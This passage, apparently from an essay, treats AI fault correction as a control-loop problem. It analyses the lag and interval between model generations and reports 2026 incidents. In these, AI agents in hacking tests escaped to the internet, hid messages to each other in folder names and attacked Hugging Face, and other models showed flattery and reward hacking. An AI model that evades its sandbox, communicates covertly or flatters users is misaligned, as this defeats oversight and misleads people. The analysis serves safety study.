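A gain of one half is stable in every row except the last. For the longest lag, halving the interval raises the smallest settled error without oscillation from 4b to 9.5b, where b is the bias per generation. If b is 2 points, the error rises from 8 points to 19. If the bias halved along with the interval, the error would rise only from 8 points to 9.5.

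These values of d are probably too low, because each lag ends when the company notices the fault, and it can't correct a successor until it has worked out what to change. The Medicare lag is five days short of a 60-day interval, so one more week to prepare a correction would make d equal to 1 and reduce the highest gain without oscillation from 1 to a quarter. For flattery, 102 days passed between OpenAI noticing the problem and releasing GPT-5, which it had trained against flattery. OpenAI could have begun that training well before the release, so it needed between 3 and 105 days after the GPT-4o update to act.

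Models already in training also add to the delay, as they did with the goblins. Opus 5 came out the day Anthropic identified its three breaches, so its training can't have drawn on them. Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model that could have benefited.

However, all of these lags come from faults that nobody was routinely testing for. Once a company knows about a fault, it can add a test for it, as OpenAI did for flattery after April 2025, and later measurements of that fault arrive sooner. A developer might start with a low gain for a newly discovered fault and raise the gain once the test is part of every release. The error still grows by b in every generation before anyone notices the fault.

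### Is AI shortening the interval?

Anthropic has been releasing Opus models faster. Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 came out about three months apart. The next three, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, came out at intervals averaging a little under two months, and Opus 5.5 followed 60 days after Opus 5. Over the same period, Claude took over most of the company's programming.

The timing is consistent with AI-assisted research shortening the interval, but it is weak evidence of cause, because a company can also release models more often by changing less in each one. OpenAI's record offers less support. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year from May 2024, or one every ten weeks, and has released one numbered version every eight weeks since GPT-5. The difference is small, and the kinds of release differ. Neither record shows the interval coming close to halving from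 60 days to 30, so the 30-day rows describe a possible future pace.

AI tools may also shorten the lag. OpenAI's coding tool Codex helped find the reward behind the goblins by comparing answers with and without them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access by reviewing billions of past agent runs, far more than people could read. If AI halved both the lag and the interval, d would stay the same. d would rise only if AI sped up the development of new models more than the discovery and repair of their faults.

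### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause to measure and correct, much as Millidge proposed. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and it suspended access. It used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

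An interruption earlier in July worked less well. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, brought a rebuilt copy online within hours and blocked the routes that agents had exploited. Its hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July (GMT) agents were on the internet again. They soon found a new way to leave each other messages, using folder names. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the original message board and internet access were available. OpenAI had repaired the environment in two days, but the models resumed work with whatever dispositions they had already learned.

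The response to the Hugging Face attack was much broader. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and of the models derived from it, so the fault couldn't pass to further descendants in the meantime. OpenAI has no single date for resuming and decides on each use of these models separately, requiring restricted environments, monitoring and review.

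Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. This prevented further break-ins, but a pause in testing alone does not reduce the delay d. If training continues during the pause, the latest measurement gets older and d grows.

A developer could eliminate the delay by waiting for each result before training the next model. A lag of 3 days fits easily within a 60-day interval between generations, but a lag of 114 days would cut output from six generations a year to about three. Even that rate assumes someone is looking for the fault, and for most of those 114 days nobody at Anthropic was looking for it.
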